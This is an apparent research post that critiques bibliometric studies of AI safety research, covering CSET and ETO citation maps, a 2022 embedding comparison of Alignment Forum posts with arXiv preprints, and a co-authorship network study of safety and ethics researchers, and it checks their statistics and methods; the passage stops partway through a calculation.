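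The position of "Concrete Problems" is weaker evidence. The algorithm generally assigns a paper to one cluster, even if researchers in many fields cite it. If 1,000 papers cited "Concrete Problems", 300 of them in #54141 and 100 in each of seven technical clusters, the algorithm would probably put it in #54141, although 70% of those papers were in technical clusters. Modularity also favours small clusters in such cases, because a paper will have more links to a large cluster by chance alone. Toner and Acharya did not report how many citations ran between #54141 and the eight technical clusters, which would have been a much better test.

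The books by Kurzweil, Bostrom and Moravec are even weaker evidence, because they may have had no part in forming cluster #54141. The original method built clusters from articles with both references and citations, then added works without recorded references according to what cited them. Toner and Acharya also suspected that many papers cited *Mind Children* only for Moravec's observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for computers, so works in the same cluster don't necessarily share a view of AI.

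The choice of keywords can't have separated the papers, because CSET had formed the clusters before Toner and Acharya searched them. Their keywords included "superintelligence" and "AI alignment", which suit #54141 well, but the test for AI papers excluded that cluster. CSET had trained its classifier to recognise AI research using arXiv papers filed under categories such as machine learning, so a philosophical essay about AI could easily fail the test. Rahkovsky and colleagues also counted all English-language articles from before 2010 as non-AI.

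The keywords affected which technical work represented safety in the comparison. For example, 60 papers on corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) would make up only 3% of a cluster of 2,000 reinforcement learning papers. This is below the 5% threshold, so the search would miss them unless the cluster had enough other keyword papers. The method favoured subjects large enough to have their own clusters, which were likely to have independent origins. Technical papers closer to the forums' ideas may have been elsewhere on the map.

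The effect of the missing forum posts on the map is harder to assess. A post cited by both a philosopher and a machine learning researcher would link their papers and pull them towards the same cluster. But thousands of papers on adversarial examples already cited one another, so a few posts would hardly have moved them. Adding the posts might even have widened the gap, since posts that mostly cite Bostrom and other posts would have enlarged cluster #54141. Nobody appears to have rebuilt the map with forum posts.

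Separate roots therefore look like the better explanation for most research on adversarial examples and robot learning. The map doesn't support the same conclusion about research on deceptive systems or corrigibility, because Toner and Acharya's method could not isolate that research.

### A different set of keywords

A later CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), shows how much the starting vocabulary matters. It used 13 terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including fairness, privacy, safety and robustness, to search for "trustworthy AI" in a rebuilt map. It found 18 clusters in which at least 25% of papers used one of the terms.

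Toner and Acharya listed the closest match on the rebuilt map for each of their clusters, so the two selections can be compared. All three robustness clusters and the larger interpretability cluster have a match among the 18, but none of the reward-learning clusters do. Toney and Probasco's list had no term for learning goals from people, and their selection left out that branch of safety research.

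Some clusters instead covered privacy topics such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on separate devices. The ten works that papers in the 18 clusters cited most came from three clusters, on adversarial attacks, explainable AI and federated learning. "Concrete Problems" was not among the ten, though it would have needed at least 2,288 such citations to make the list.

One of the 18 clusters, on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning systems, matches a cluster that Toner and Acharya had discarded. They found no coherent theme in its papers, which covered negotiation and English classes as well as interpretability. The cluster may have changed when CSET rebuilt the map, or counting keywords may have been a looser test than reading the papers.

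ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles from the previous five years in the 18 clusters, close to ETO's figure at the time of about 30,000 AI safety articles. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because ETO's definition of safety excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, which fills several of the 18 clusters.

### ETO's counts of safety articles

For its newer figures, ETO counts individual articles instead of whole clusters. A safety paper therefore counts wherever it lies on the map, which avoids one weakness of the 2022 study. The count depends on a definition of safety research and on the software that applies it.

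ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that deployed AI systems do what people intend, with minimal harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, monitoring, testing and some governance work. It excludes research agendas and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future work are less likely to count.

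ETO's definition excludes much of what appears on the forums, so many Alignment Forum posts would fail it even if ETO added every post to its corpus. Much of cluster #54141 would also fail, and perhaps "Concrete Problems" too, since it set out problems for others to solve. ETO's figures measure the growth of applied safety research in a broad sense and would miss much of the conceptual work behind it.

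ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop the software. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, their labels matched ETO's on 75%. In tests, 73.1% of the articles that the software marked as safety research were correctly marked (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall). At those rates, a count of 45,000 would correspond to about 41,000 real safety articles (45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798), since the wrongly included articles and the missed ones largely cancel out. However, some of the test articles came from safety-related conferences and workshops, so precision is probably lower across all AI research, where safety papers are much rarer.

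ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* presented the first results in 2024, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated them in 2025. The newest national figures are in ETO's Research Almanac, an online collection of research statistics that switched to 2019–2024 data this year.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 | About 56,000 (calculated from national shares) |
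| Growth from first to last year | 315% | 312% | – |
| Share of AI research | 2% | 2% | – |
| Citations per safety article | 33 | 28 | – |
| Citations per AI article | 16 | 16 | – |
| Articles with US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited articles with US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited articles with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

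Safety research more than quadrupled over each of the first two periods but stayed at about 2% of AI research because the whole field was growing. The rise from Toner and Acharya's "less than 1%" to ETO's 2% is not evidence that safety's share grew, since ETO included subjects such as bias and counted articles from across the whole map. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, put safety at 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 at three selective conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

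The high citation average shows that other researchers use safety papers. Judging the forums' influence requires knowing what the safety papers themselves draw on, which the average doesn't measure.

ETO described the apparent American decline relative to Europe among top-cited articles as "a couple percentage points" between its first two editions. By its own published figures, however, the American lead in that group shrank from 43 points to 27.

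Revised data explain at least part of the later fall. The American share for 2018–2023 was 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, but the ETO table for 2019–2024 gives only 11,829. The newer count should be higher, because it replaces 2018 with 2024 and the same table shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved data on authors' affiliations, which is a likely cause of the lower count.

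Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, according to the same table. The true figure may be higher. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract and warns that data for the latest two years may be incomplete.

The Almanac's list of companies shows how broad its definition of AI safety is. Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Work published only on a company's own website wouldn't count, which may lower the AI laboratories' totals more than Bosch's. Even so, the list describes a different field from the one people have in mind when they argue about LessWrong.

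The clusters that ETO singled out in 2024 fit the same pattern. Their themes were data poisoning (corrupting the examples a system learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

### Why clusters change when CSET rebuilds the map

CSET has rebuilt the map several times, and cluster #54141 no longer exists. Today's map therefore can't be used to check whether "Concrete Problems" has moved closer to the technical papers in that cluster.

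| Version | Clusters | Links between papers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with data from 2020 | 126,915 | Citations |
| August 2021 | More than 120,000 | Citations |
| Late 2023 | More than 85,000 | Citations |
| December 2025 | Nearly 92,000 | Citations and similar titles and abstracts |

CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* explains that the August 2021 rebuild added data, switched to a more stable method and renumbered every cluster. Toner and Acharya named #44272 as the closest match for #54141, but the two may not be identical, and two more rebuilds have followed. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that the 2025 clusters "do not map one-to-one" onto their predecessors.

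The Leiden algorithm involves chance, so clusters can change even if the data stay the same. Rahkovsky and colleagues built maps with different random starting points and tested how well they could forecast which clusters would grow fast. Across all clusters, the accuracy score stayed between 0.16 and 0.19. For AI clusters it ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because the make-up of those clusters kept changing. Cluster borders therefore seem especially unreliable in AI.

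CSET now tries to reduce this effect. ETO's *Documentation* of the clusters describes five clustering runs with different random starting points. The team ignores any citation whose two papers share a cluster in fewer than three of the runs. This makes the clusters more stable, but it may remove the most interesting links. A paper that connects philosophical and technical work could land in either field's cluster, so the filter is more likely to discard its citations.

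The software forms clusters only from articles that are more than 1,000 days old. Papers from after about the start of 2023 therefore had no influence on the latest clusters, and the software added each one to the existing cluster with which it had the strongest connection. Most safety research on large language models is newer than that, so a new line of work on deceptive chatbots could be in a cluster defined by older papers on a neighbouring subject.

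These problems undermine any claim about change since 2020 that rests on comparing two versions of the map. Suppose a cluster on robot learning has 1,000 papers in one version, and its closest match in the next has 600. Researchers may have lost interest, or the algorithm may have moved 400 papers to a new cluster on training language models with human feedback, and the totals don't show which. ETO's *Documentation* of the public dataset, released in July 2026, states that clusters "cannot be tracked historically".

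Counting papers by publication year within a single version of a map is safer. Toner and Acharya did this and found that their robustness clusters held almost no papers from before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017. But this method applies the latest cluster boundaries to older papers, so it can't show two fields merging or splitting. To study that, an analyst would have to build one map from papers published up to 2020 and another from papers up to 2025, using the same sources and method and many random starting points for each. The analyst could then check how often pairs of papers shared a cluster in each map, for instance "Concrete Problems" and a well-known paper on inverse reinforcement learning.

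The 2025 map combines text with citations before forming clusters, so two papers with similar abstracts can now share a cluster with little citation between them. This makes the clusters more coherent by subject but less useful as evidence about sources, because a cluster alone doesn't show whether its papers cite one another or just use the same words. Because the map already uses text, it can no longer serve as an independent check on a text comparison.

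## Text comparisons of forum posts and preprints

A text comparison can include the forum posts that CSET's maps leave out. In June 2022, Kirchner and colleagues compared the text of Alignment Forum posts and research papers and placed both on the same map. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with posts from 2023 onward, so their results describe the field before ChatGPT.

### The corpus

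Kirchner and colleagues collected 53.5 million words from forums, arXiv, blogs, books, a newsletter, wikis and recorded talks. Their analysis relied on four groups of documents:

- 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, downloaded on 21 March 2022
- 707 alignment preprints from arXiv
- 1,679 other arXiv papers that those preprints cited
- 1,000 arXiv papers on quantum physics

The map includes only the posts and the alignment preprints. The team used the other two groups to help train and test a classifier. It also gathered more than 28,000 LessWrong posts as a baseline but reported no results for them.

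The team's choice of preprints favoured work that forum readers already knew. They started from the database of safety research that two people had compiled in 2020. They then added papers from two other reading lists, an alignment newsletter and their own searches, and removed anything they judged not to be about alignment. One of the reading lists was itself an Alignment Forum post. A relevant machine learning paper that nobody in these circles had noticed would probably be missing, so the corpus can't show how close the forum was to machine learning research in general.

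### From text to clusters

The analysis had four steps:

1. The team joined each preprint's title to its abstract. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.
2. SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers, turned each text into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data, reduced each embedding to two numbers, which gave every document a place on a flat map.
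4. k-means, a clustering algorithm, sorted the documents into five groups.

SPECTER learned what counts as similar from citations, as Cohan, Feldman and colleagues explain in *SPECTER* (2020). They took a model that already knew scientific vocabulary and trained it on sets of three papers: a starting paper, one that it cites and one that it does not. For each set, the training program calculated a penalty from the distances between the embeddings:

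penalty = the larger of 0 and (distance to the cited paper − distance to the uncited paper + 1)

If the cited paper is at a distance of 4 and the uncited one is at 4.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the program adjusts the model to widen the gap. If the uncited paper is at 6, the penalty is zero and the program makes no adjustment. Cohan and colleagues used about 684,000 of these sets, built from some 146,000 starting papers. The finished model requires only a title and an abstract as input, so it can also process a forum post that no database has recorded.

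UMAP finds each document's nearest neighbours among the embeddings and then arranges the points on a plane so that neighbours stay close. Kirchner and colleagues set it to use 250 neighbours per document, nearly a tenth of the corpus, which brings out the overall shape more than the fine detail. Other settings gave similar results, although the map became unstable below 40 neighbours. Reducing 768 dimensions to two can't preserve every distance, so distances on the map only roughly reflect those between the embeddings.

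k-means starts with five provisional centres and assigns each document to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its documents, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The team ran it on the full embeddings, so the distortions of the flat map did not affect the clusters.

### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

The team named each cluster based on who had written the most documents in it, then checked the names against the most common words.

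| Cluster | Subject | Documents | Mostly found on | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | arXiv | Sergey Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
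| AI governance | Political, economic and ethical questions | 383 | Alignment Forum | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and keeping systems from acting against it | 670 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (54) |

The clusters add up to 3,201 documents, although the posts and preprints together number only 2,845. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference.

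Posts and preprints tended to fall in different parts of the map, with no sharp border between them. In 2022, then, the forum and arXiv had different specialities with a good deal of overlap, and the forum was not simply an early outlet for work that appeared on arXiv.

A few people wrote much of the theory. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations account for up to 444 of its 988 documents, or 45%. In tool alignment, the top five account for at most 13%. Both figures would be lower if some of these people wrote together. SPECTER was not given authors' names, but its input included their vocabulary, so the position of "the forum" on this part of the map depends heavily on how a few people write.

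### The apparent fall in preprints after 2019

Kirchner and colleagues initially found that the number of alignment preprints on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that their source lists caused the apparent drop, since the main list dated from 2020 and they had extended it by hand.

To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment preprints from the 1,679 papers those preprints cited. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0% to 100%. They set the weights using 80% of the papers and tested the classifier on the rest.

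The classifier reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would score a randomly chosen alignment preprint above a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The result is modest, but the task was hard because SPECTER is trained to place papers close to the papers they cite, and the classifier had to tell such papers apart.

The team then scored every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence. They classified papers scoring above 75% as alignment research, a cut-off they chose by checking how forum posts scored and reading individual papers. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original 707. With these included, the number of preprints grew as fast as the number of forum posts, and the five clusters were still recognisable.

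Outdated lists are by far the most plausible reason for the original drop, but the size of the correction is much less certain because the team did not report how many of the 4,621 papers were about alignment. In such a large collection, even a small error rate can add many unrelated papers. Hypothetically, if the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of 50,000 unrelated papers, 2,500 of the additions would be mistakes. The cut-off also favoured papers that resembled forum posts, so the corrected corpus is a poor basis for judging how similar posts and preprints are.

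### Whether similar texts share a source

The classifier also produced the study's best evidence of a connection between posts and preprints. Although it was trained only on arXiv papers, it gave high scores to Alignment Forum posts. The posts therefore resembled the alignment preprints more than they resembled the AI papers those preprints cited.

A better control group would have made this result more convincing. The classifier rejected papers on quantum physics, but these have little in common with either group. It might have accepted any informal essay, because essays look even less like technical papers than alignment preprints do. The thousands of LessWrong posts on subjects other than AI would have been a good test. If they had scored as high as the Alignment Forum posts, the classifier would have been responding to style more than subject.

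Some posts resemble a preprint because they announce it. Kirchner and colleagues mention that people often cross-post or announce blog posts and reports on the forum, but they describe no step to find posts that duplicate preprints. Such pairs make the two groups look more alike. Using opening paragraphs in place of abstracts probably makes them look less alike, since a post may begin with an anecdote or a reply to someone else. Nobody has measured either effect, so it's unclear which is larger.

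Similarity between two texts does not show which influenced the other, but Kirchner and colleagues concluded from publication dates that alignment foundations was the historical origin of the field. However, this applies only to work that their sources had recognised as alignment research, and some related work, such as inverse reinforcement learning, is older than LessWrong.

Posts and papers can also become more alike because both respond to the same events. The LessWrong study *From paperclips to bombs* offers a likely example. It compared 884 posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers wrote 32 sample sentences about abstract dangers, such as nanobots turning all matter into paperclips, and 32 about tangible ones, such as people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. They embedded the posts and the sentences,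 and scored each post for each type of danger:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest sentence + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32 sentences

Each post went into the category with the higher score. These classifications matched the researchers' own judgement on 85% of a sample of 40 posts. The share of posts about tangible dangers rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT appeared, although many posts mixed the two types and more cautious versions of the analysis gave a smaller shift. Machine learning researchers could test ChatGPT too. If they began writing about the same dangers, the two literatures would have become more similar even if neither group had read the other's work.

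SPECTER was trained on citations, so the comparison is only a partly independent check on citation maps. It still has some value because the model was never given the reference lists of the documents on the map, but a model trained on text alone would provide a stronger check.

The training may even make indirect influence harder to find. Of the uncited papers that Cohan and colleagues used, two in five were cited by one of the starting paper's references. In the invented example from the start, conference paper X cites preprint P, which cites post A. If all three had been in the training data, the program could have used A as an uncited document for X and learned to place X closer to P than to A. This is sensible for recommending papers to readers, but an idea from the forum would often reach a conference paper through an intermediate document like P.

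Kirchner and colleagues chose the number of clusters by trying several and looking for the point at which adding more stopped improving the fit by much. They acknowledge that the choice was partly subjective. A later project on the EA Forum sorted the site's posts from 2024 and 2025 into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters. With two clusters, Kirchner's map might have suggested a theoretical field and an applied one, and with thirty it might have revealed small subjects that posts and preprints shared equally. The gradual transition between the forum and arXiv is a safer finding than the five-part division because it doesn't depend on the number of clusters.

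### Links from posts and preprints

If ideas flowed from machine learning research to the forums, shared vocabulary could be a sign that the forums depend on that research. The links in forum posts would be useful evidence, but the available data are patchy.

For the preprints, Kirchner and colleagues collected only references to other arXiv papers, which leaves out books, journals and forum posts. They found 1,679 cited papers outside the alignment group, or about 2.4 for each of the 707 preprints. That is surprisingly low for a field in which one paper often has dozens of references. The exclusions may explain part of the gap, as may several preprints citing the same paper, but the collection was probably also incomplete.

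Links among forum posts are easier to count, because LessWrong records each link from one post to another as a "pingback". The December 2023 list *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* ranks the top 100 posts of 2022 by the combined karma (net score from readers' votes) of the posts that linked to them. Almost all of the 100 are about AI. The table shows the first four and the seventh.

| Post | Links from other posts | Combined karma of linking posts | Average karma |
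|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | 158 | 12,484 | 79 |
| "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | 73 | 8,134 | 111 |
| "A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn" | 96 | 7,704 | 80 |
| "Simulators" | 127 | 7,699 | 61 |
| "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking" | 48 | 3,450 | 72 |

The ranking depends on how links are weighted. "Simulators" had 127 links and "Death With Dignity" only 73, but the posts linking to "Death With Dignity" were more popular. Self-citation also affects the list. One author joked in the comments that their posts would probably all disappear if the count excluded self-citations. Nine of the 100 posts belong to a single series on brain-like AI, whose instalments may well link to one another.

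These figures show that forum authors build on one another's posts, much as academics build on papers. They don't show that forum authors ignore academic research, because the list counts only links within LessWrong. It also isn't always clear whether a link is meant to cite a post or a paper. The top 100 includes "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations", which is also the title of an arXiv paper, and some of the links from 19 posts may have been meant to cite the paper.

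No one appears to have published a count of LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts that link to arXiv. The closest attempt is *AI discourse analyzed*, which ranked the websites linked most often in discussions of AI. It pooled links from LessWrong, the EA Forum, Twitter and Substack, so a high rank for arXiv could come mainly from researchers promoting their papers on Twitter. Counting the links in forum posts alone would be fairly simple, since the posts are public and arXiv addresses follow a standard format.

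### Newer maps and the state of the dataset

Several people have since made maps of AI safety papers using embeddings, but the ones that cover papers leave out the forums.

The most detailed account is *AI Safety Landscape*, a student project by moiri-gamboni that covered 112,313 arXiv papers. It used a newer embedding model and a clustering algorithm that can leave out documents that fit no cluster well. This produced 153 clusters and left about half of the papers unclustered. A language model then named each cluster and rated its relevance to AI safety. It gave 0.9 out of 1 to research on autonomous vehicles in dense traffic and 0.8 to the diagnosis of heart disease from electrocardiograms, which suggests that the ratings reflect a rather broad definition of AI safety.

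The project included only papers in arXiv's cs.AI section, which moiri-gamboni later called a major mistake. Many safety papers are listed only under cs.LG, the machine learning section. One is "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", about using AI systems safely even if they try to undermine the safeguards. The finished map had no cluster on existential risk. Kirchner's team had also searched cs.AI for missing preprints, so their correction probably left out papers listed only under cs.LG too.

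Another project, ai-safety-graph's *AI Safety Pipeline & Visualisation*, uses SPECTER2, a successor to SPECTER. It draws on arXiv's computer science, statistics and economics papers, not only those in cs.AI. A keyword search narrows down the papers, and a second filter keeps those whose embeddings are close to the average of a hand-picked set from August 2024 to August 2025. This makes the map more current than Kirchner's, but it includes only arXiv papers.

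A third project, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, used citations to find its papers. The author started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then selected and summarised about 3,000 that it confidently judged to be AI safety research. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. The author acknowledges that this method under-represents blog posts and has been working on a way to add forum posts.

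That author is building on StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the successor to Kirchner's dataset. Volunteers maintain it, and it combines arXiv papers with blogs, video transcripts and "selected posts" from LessWrong and the EA Forum. It includes the full text, author and date of each document, which would be enough to repeat the 2022 comparison. However, one maintainer wrote in the comments on the Claude project that the public copy was out of date and that they themselves were the main bottleneck to updating it.

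A new comparison could draw on far more forum writing. Lightcone Infrastructure's index of LessWrong tags lists 20,017 posts about AI, more than nine times the number of Alignment Forum posts on Kirchner's map. Most research on large language models is also newer than that map. The overlap between the forum and arXiv may have grown since 2022 as LessWrong's authors turned to risks from existing systems, or it may have shrunk as more machine learning researchers with no connection to the forums took up safety.

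## Co-authorship networks since 2020

Unlike citation maps and text comparisons, which link documents, a co-authorship network links people. Co-authors discuss ideas that never reach a reference list, so the network could reveal influence that citations miss. Two teams have built networks of AI safety authors that include papers from after 2020, but neither set out to study the forums. One measured how far apart safety and AI ethics researchers are in the network, and the other studied how universities and companies collaborate.

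### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

The larger study is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which Roytburg and Miller released in December 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026. They suspected that researchers working on controlling powerful systems and those working on fairness and accountability had become separate communities. To test this, they collected the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve venues: four large AI conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), five language-processing venues, and three smaller conferences on ethics, fairness and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. They left out preprints, partly because these had not passed peer review and partly because the same work might be counted twice.

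Two filters then reduced the collection:

1. A paper had to contain at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. About 11,800 papers did.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, read each title and abstract and decided whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. It kept 6,442 papers, which had 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers, a third about safety, a third about ethics and a third about neither. The safety keywords found 90.7% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords 80% of the ethics papers. The true rates may be lower, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The second filter could not recover papers that the first had missed.

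The false-positive rates were high, at 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they added the language model. These rates are hard to reconcile with the main run, because the unrelated test papers came from NeurIPS and only 12.8% of all NeurIPS papers passed the keyword filter. The test and the main run may have applied the keywords differently, for example to different parts of the text, so the test is weak evidence about errors in the final corpus.

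The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113. They agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120, and kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If both people had accepted half of the papers, kappa would be 0.85, which is still good.

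The keywords determine what "safety" means in this study. Some, such as "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", name subjects that forum readers would recognise at once. Others, such as "out-of-distribution", "formal verification" and "explainability", cover research that could easily be unrelated to LessWrong. A third of the final corpus came from the language-processing venues.

### How authors became "safety" or "ethics" researchers

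The same keywords decided which side a paper was on:

score = safety keywords matched / all safety and ethics keywords matched

Papers that scored 1 were "pure" safety, those that scored 0 were "pure" ethics, and those in between were "mixed". Roytburg and Miller then combined the scores of each author's papers and labelled the authors in the same way.

| | Papers | All authors | Authors with at least two papers |
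|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

The author network includes only the 4,564 people in the last column, because including everyone else made the ties too sparse. By the study's labels, just over half of the researchers who published on these subjects more than once had touched on both safety and ethics. A single ethics keyword in one paper is enough to reclassify a safety author as mixed, but even so, this overlap fits poorly with the claim that the two fields hardly meet.

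### What the 83.1% counts

The main result is that 83.1% of ties join members of the same group, a measure called homophily. The figure is 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller call this the clearest evidence of a schism.

It may look strange that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. The reason is that a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figures for both groups. This makes it possible to work out which ties went into the calculation. For every safety–ethics tie, let there be s ties within safety and e ties within ethics. Then:

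- s / (s + 1) = 0.735, so s = 2.77
- e / (e + 1) = 0.682, so e = 2.14
- overall homophily = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

The result matches the published figure exactly. The same formula, which allows for only two kinds of author, also reproduces, to within rounding, the figures the study gives after removing up to 400 of the best-connected authors.

Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated the ties of mixed authors. Presumably they left them out, in which case the 83.1% figure excludes the ties of 51% of the people in the network.

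That reading has a problem, though. An author is pure safety only if all their papers are, and the same goes for ethics, so a paper co-written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to be both. A network of pure authors would therefore contain no safety–ethics ties, and its homophily would be 100%. Since the published figure requires such ties, it seems more likely that each mixed author was put into whichever group was closer. The arithmetic fits both readings, but the code released with the published version should show which is right. On either reading, the study is wrong to present the 83.1% as describing ties between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

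Some homophily would appear even if people chose co-authors at random. With 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, random pairing would put two members of the same group together about half the time:

0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 0.51

The baseline is almost the same when calculated from each group's share of the counted ties instead of its number of authors, so it doesn't depend on how the study treated mixed authors. The observed 83.1% is far above the baseline.

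Part of that gap arises because the same papers determine both the co-authorship ties and the authors' labels. Suppose that half of all papers are about safety, that every author writes three papers on randomly assigned subjects, and that each author is labelled by the field of most of their papers. If two authors share one paper, and it is about safety, each gets the safety label if at least one of their other two papers is also about safety, which has a 75% chance. Their labels therefore match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, even though neither prefers co-authors from their own field. If labels were assigned at random, they would match 50% of the time.

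Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two null models, and neither removes this effect. The first kept the network and shuffled the labels among authors. This breaks the link between an author's label and the papers it was based on, so the comparison can't separate a preference for one's own field from an effect of the labeling method. A better test would shuffle the labels among papers, keep the author lists, and then relabel the authors.

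In the second null model they kept each author's number of ties but rewired the ties at random. This common method suits co-authorship badly because a paper with ten authors creates 45 ties at once, and rewiring treats each tie as if it had formed separately. *The role of bipartite structure in R&D collaboration networks* (2019) compared randomization methods on institutions that had patented together and judged it misleading to rewire a finished network. The rewired networks had far too few groups in which every member is tied to every other. *Structural Cohesion* (2015) used an alternative for nuclear physicists, which is to reassign papers to scientists at random and then derive the ties, keeping the number of papers per scientist and the number of authors per paper unchanged.

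The study's second network links papers that share an author. Homophily is 71.2% overall but only 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the safety papers' counted ties lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figures to a small number of "bridge" authors who write for both sides. That may be right, but many mixed authors would have the same effect, and their table lists 2,328 mixed authors.

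### The authors in the middle

Roytburg and Miller studied how safety and ethics authors connect by tracing the shortest co-authorship paths between them. If A has written with B, and B with C, but A and C have never written together, the shortest path from A to C runs through B. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups.

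| Safety–ethics shortest paths that run through | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

In the shuffled-labels column, where the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the top 1% are still on 52.9% of the paths between the two groups. The figure with the real labels is about five points higher, a difference that is statistically significant but a small part of the total. A few well-connected people link much of this network, whichever two groups one compares.

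Such concentration is normal in science. In *Who is the best connected scientist?* (2000), Newman studied co-authorship among physicists, biomedical researchers and computer scientists from 1995 to 1999. In his physics data, 64% of the average scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator, and 98% ran through the top ten. Newman measured concentration among each scientist's own collaborators rather than in the top 1% of the whole network, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, they make it unsurprising that most shortest paths in AI research also run through a few people.

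Roytburg and Miller's table also contradicts their claim that the connection between safety and ethics is fragile because it decays much faster than in the null models when the best-connected authors are removed. After 200 removals, the top 5%'s share of paths had fallen by 37 points in the actual network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. The top 1%'s share dropped to zero in all three networks after the first 100 removals, presumably because those removals included all 46 people in the top 1%. A falling share shows only that paths have moved to other people, not that the two groups have lost contact.

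Namesakes are another possible source of error. If software treats a safety researcher and an ethics researcher with the same name as one person, it creates a false link between the two fields. *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011) examined a network in which nobody had separated namesakes. It found that 98% of the ordinary nodes represented one person, compared with 88.9% of the hubs that linked different clusters. Roytburg and Miller describe no step for separating namesakes, though their sources may already have separated some. Merged namesakes would make a few "authors" look more important as brokers than any real person is, and make the two fields look less separate.

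### Reach within a few hops

Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five hops of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled.

| Pairs within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics | Safety–ethics minus the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hops | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% | −1.4 points |
| 5 hops | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% | −2.4 points |
| 7 hops | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | −1.0 point (not significant) |

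At five hops, an ethics author was more likely to reach a random safety author (16.9%) than another ethics author (15.0%), which one would not expect if the two communities were isolated from each other. The low figure for cross-group pairs is largely due to the ethics authors having few connections among themselves. The cross-group figure was lower than both within-group figures only at three hops.

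The 21.5% is probably too demanding a benchmark as well. Shuffling labels gives the average reach of all the pairs that could have received them. If only pure authors took part, about 30% of pairs would be safety–safety, 20% ethics–ethics and 50% safety–ethics, and the average would be:

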